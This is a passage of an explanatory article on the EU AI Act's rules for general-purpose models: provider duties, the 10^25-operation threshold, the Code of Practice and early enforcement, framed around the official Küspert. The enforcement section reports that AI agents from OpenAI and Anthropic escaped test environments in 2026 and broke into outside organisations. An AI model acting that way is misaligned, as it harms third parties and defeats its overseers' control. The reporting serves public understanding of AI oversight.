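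### What providers must do

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. This definition applies however the provider releases the model. The rules cover providers anywhere in the world that place a model on the EU market, even free of charge.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
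|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities and downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the documentation when they supervise a provider, and downstream developers need it to meet their own obligations under the Act when they build products with the model. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications, for example, has to know enough about the model's limits to manage the risks of its own system.

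### The threshold of 10^25 operations

A model falls into the stricter tier if it matches the most advanced models or has an equivalent impact. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. Training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the final Code of Practice.

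For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

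A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twelfth of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. These figures roughly match the largest Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, which Meta released for download in 2023 and 2024 respectively.

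The main advantage of counting operations is that providers can estimate the total in advance, whereas they can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Providers reserve computing power long before training ends, so the Act can require them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

However, the number of operations does not measure what a model can do, and a developer with better data or methods may get the same abilities from less computing. To allow for errors, the Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risks, and lets the Commission place one below it in the stricter tier because of its abilities, number of users or the tools it can use.

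*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief from Küspert's former think tank, criticised the threshold as too broad. The drafters of the Code of Practice wanted the stricter rules to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time, but the threshold captured about 33 models in July 2025. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because one provider can have several models. If the threshold captures too many models, the Commission can change it without reopening the Act.

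### The final law and her 2023 writing

The Act matches Küspert's published views on some points and differs from them on others. A match does not show that she was responsible for a provision. The Parliament adopted its position five weeks before her report with Maham came out, and many researchers were making similar arguments. Once at the Commission, she also represented the institution rather than herself.

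The February article had called for a definition that captures degrees of generality, with a code of conduct as a stopgap. The Act contains no scale of generality. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treats models with at least a billion parameters and large amounts of training data as general. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a different rule of thumb, 10^23 training operations plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. The smaller model in the worked example meets this test, so its provider would have the basic duties but not the stricter ones. Both tests measure size more than generality. The Code of Practice did not supply the missing definition either, because the Commission excluded definitions from the code's scope.

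The law differs most clearly from the article in how it treats open-source models, which Küspert and her co-authors wanted to hold to the same main requirements as closed ones. The Act excuses open-source providers in the lower tier from the documentation duties if they publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. Downstream developers can learn a good deal from that material, but it need not cover how the provider tested the model, which competitors with closed models must document. This is a version of the market distortion the article warned about, though documentation costs little compared with training.

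The stricter tier has no open-source exemption, which is much closer to what the article recommended. The Commission accepted that some protections are hard to maintain after others have downloaded a model, and concluded that providers may need to assess and reduce systemic risks before release. The Act also reflects the article's distinction between volunteers and businesses. Under another recital, a provider that makes money from its model, for instance by charging for it or for support, should not benefit from the open-source exemption.

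The Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the July 2023 report, where the systemic risks were concentrated economic power, ideological homogenisation and change too fast for society. The Commission's examples of systemic risk under the Act are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and models that escape their developers' control. The report had classed weapons under misuse and uncontrolled AI under accidents.

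The Code of Practice names four risks that providers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of the three systemic risks in Maham and Küspert's report is on the list. Providers must also look for other risks to society, but problems such as market power require measures beyond the Act, as the two had argued.

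Oversight is the point of closest agreement. The February article called for governments to have their own technical experts, and the AI Office now has a safety unit. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office, according to an AI Office presentation published by Digdir, Norway's digitalisation agency. In a July 2025 keynote, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, the Office's director, Sioli, described a tender for outside help to build capacity for evaluation and enforcement, and a network of evaluators.

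The article's suggestion that academics and civil society might inspect models independently has had less success. Civil society has a place in an advisory forum, but this doesn't give it access to the models. Soder and Prović considered technical expertise the AI Office's first challenge, since a legal right to examine a model is of little use without the staff to do it.

### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

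The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how. European standards bodies would normally supply the details, but that can take years. The AI Office therefore organised the drafting of a Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote over eleven months with comments from more than 1,000 participants. It came out in July 2025, two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the rules began to apply.

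The Code of Practice's chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers, though some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements. The chapter on safety and security concerns only models with systemic risk. Before such a model is finished, its provider must write down what level of risk it would consider unacceptable. The provider then evaluates the model at set points in development and compares the results with those limits. Depending on the outcome, it can proceed, add safeguards or stop. It sends the AI Office a report at or shortly after release, so the Office does not license models beforehand.

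Signing the Code is voluntary and does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act. The AI Office can take a provider's commitments into account when it monitors the provider or sets a fine. Soder and Prović expected providers that demonstrated compliance another way to face closer scrutiny, which would make the Code the practical choice for most.

The Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, explain whom the rules cover. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the larger model in the worked example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Very few downstream developers have such resources, so responsibility for the model usually stays with the company that built it. This fits the February article's principle of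 assigning duties to those who can carry them out.

Critics attacked the Code from opposite sides. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In its questions and answers, the Commission says that providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. This means they don't have to sign the Code, but it doesn't address the complaint about what the Code contains.

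Soder and Prović thought the final text was too weak on whistleblowing. Earlier drafts protected whistleblowers, but the final text only refers to an existing EU directive, which would probably not help employees in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for reporting suspected breaches. An engineer in California can use it anonymously, but would have little protection if their employer found out.

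The Code also calls for "state of the art" safeguards without naming them. This keeps the Code from going out of date, but it leaves providers and the AI Office to argue over what is good enough. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief, Torchio and Goodger (2025) wanted a discussion of amendments for future versions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Act itself. The stated aim of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was to reduce the burden on businesses, and its best-known change was a delay of up to 16 months for the high-risk rules. The Commission's summary of the proposal lists no cuts to the core duties of model providers. In Küspert's field, the proposal would mainly give the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems built on general-purpose models and AI embedded in very large online platforms.

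### The first test of the AI Office's powers

Providers have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in extreme cases order a model off the market.

The first test of the rules concerns AI agents that left test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the Code of Practice. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents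 voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

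In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission's preliminary view is that the Act covers agents. In its published answers, it explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. It is harder to say whether the Act covers an agent that its developer is still testing.

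One provision of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case rely on this exemption, since both incidents happened during tests. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that "may stem from the development" of those models. More than a year before the incidents, the Commission cited this duty in its questions and answers as one of several that apply during development.

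The Commission's reading has the advantage of giving those words some effect, because a duty concerning development would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. The companies could reply that the duty covers flaws that arise in development and cause harm after release, such as tampered training data. Their argument would be stronger for a model they never placed on the market than for a new version of one already on sale.

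If the exemption covers these incidents, any AI developer could cause serious harm to outsiders during a test without breaching this part of the Act, although other laws, such as those on computer crime, might still apply. In 2023, Maham and Küspert pointed to Parliament proposals under which providers would reduce foreseeable risks throughout development. Küspert published that view before the final text existed, so it does not show how she reads the exemption now.

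### Küspert's appearances as an official

Küspert's only traceable public appearance for the AI Office is the Cambridge panel of May 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's online programme (2025), it was the two-hour closing session of the workshop and followed a keynote by the economist Philippe Aghion called "Should we fear AI?". This version lists two other speakers: Mike Walker of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority and Aled Owen of Responsible AI UK.

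The programme does not record what Küspert said. The background paper from the Bennett Institute for Public Policy sets out the organisers' questions rather than her views. Some of those questions are close to her 2023 work, including whether competition policy could limit the power of a few mainly American model developers.

She spoke five days after the Act's deadline for the Code of Practice and two months before the final version appeared. There is no record of whether she discussed the delay or worked on the Code at all. The Commission's guidelines and answers to questions are unsigned institutional documents, so they are not evidence of her personal opinions. The press reports on OpenAI and Anthropic quote Virkkunen and a spokesperson, not the officials who handle the cases.
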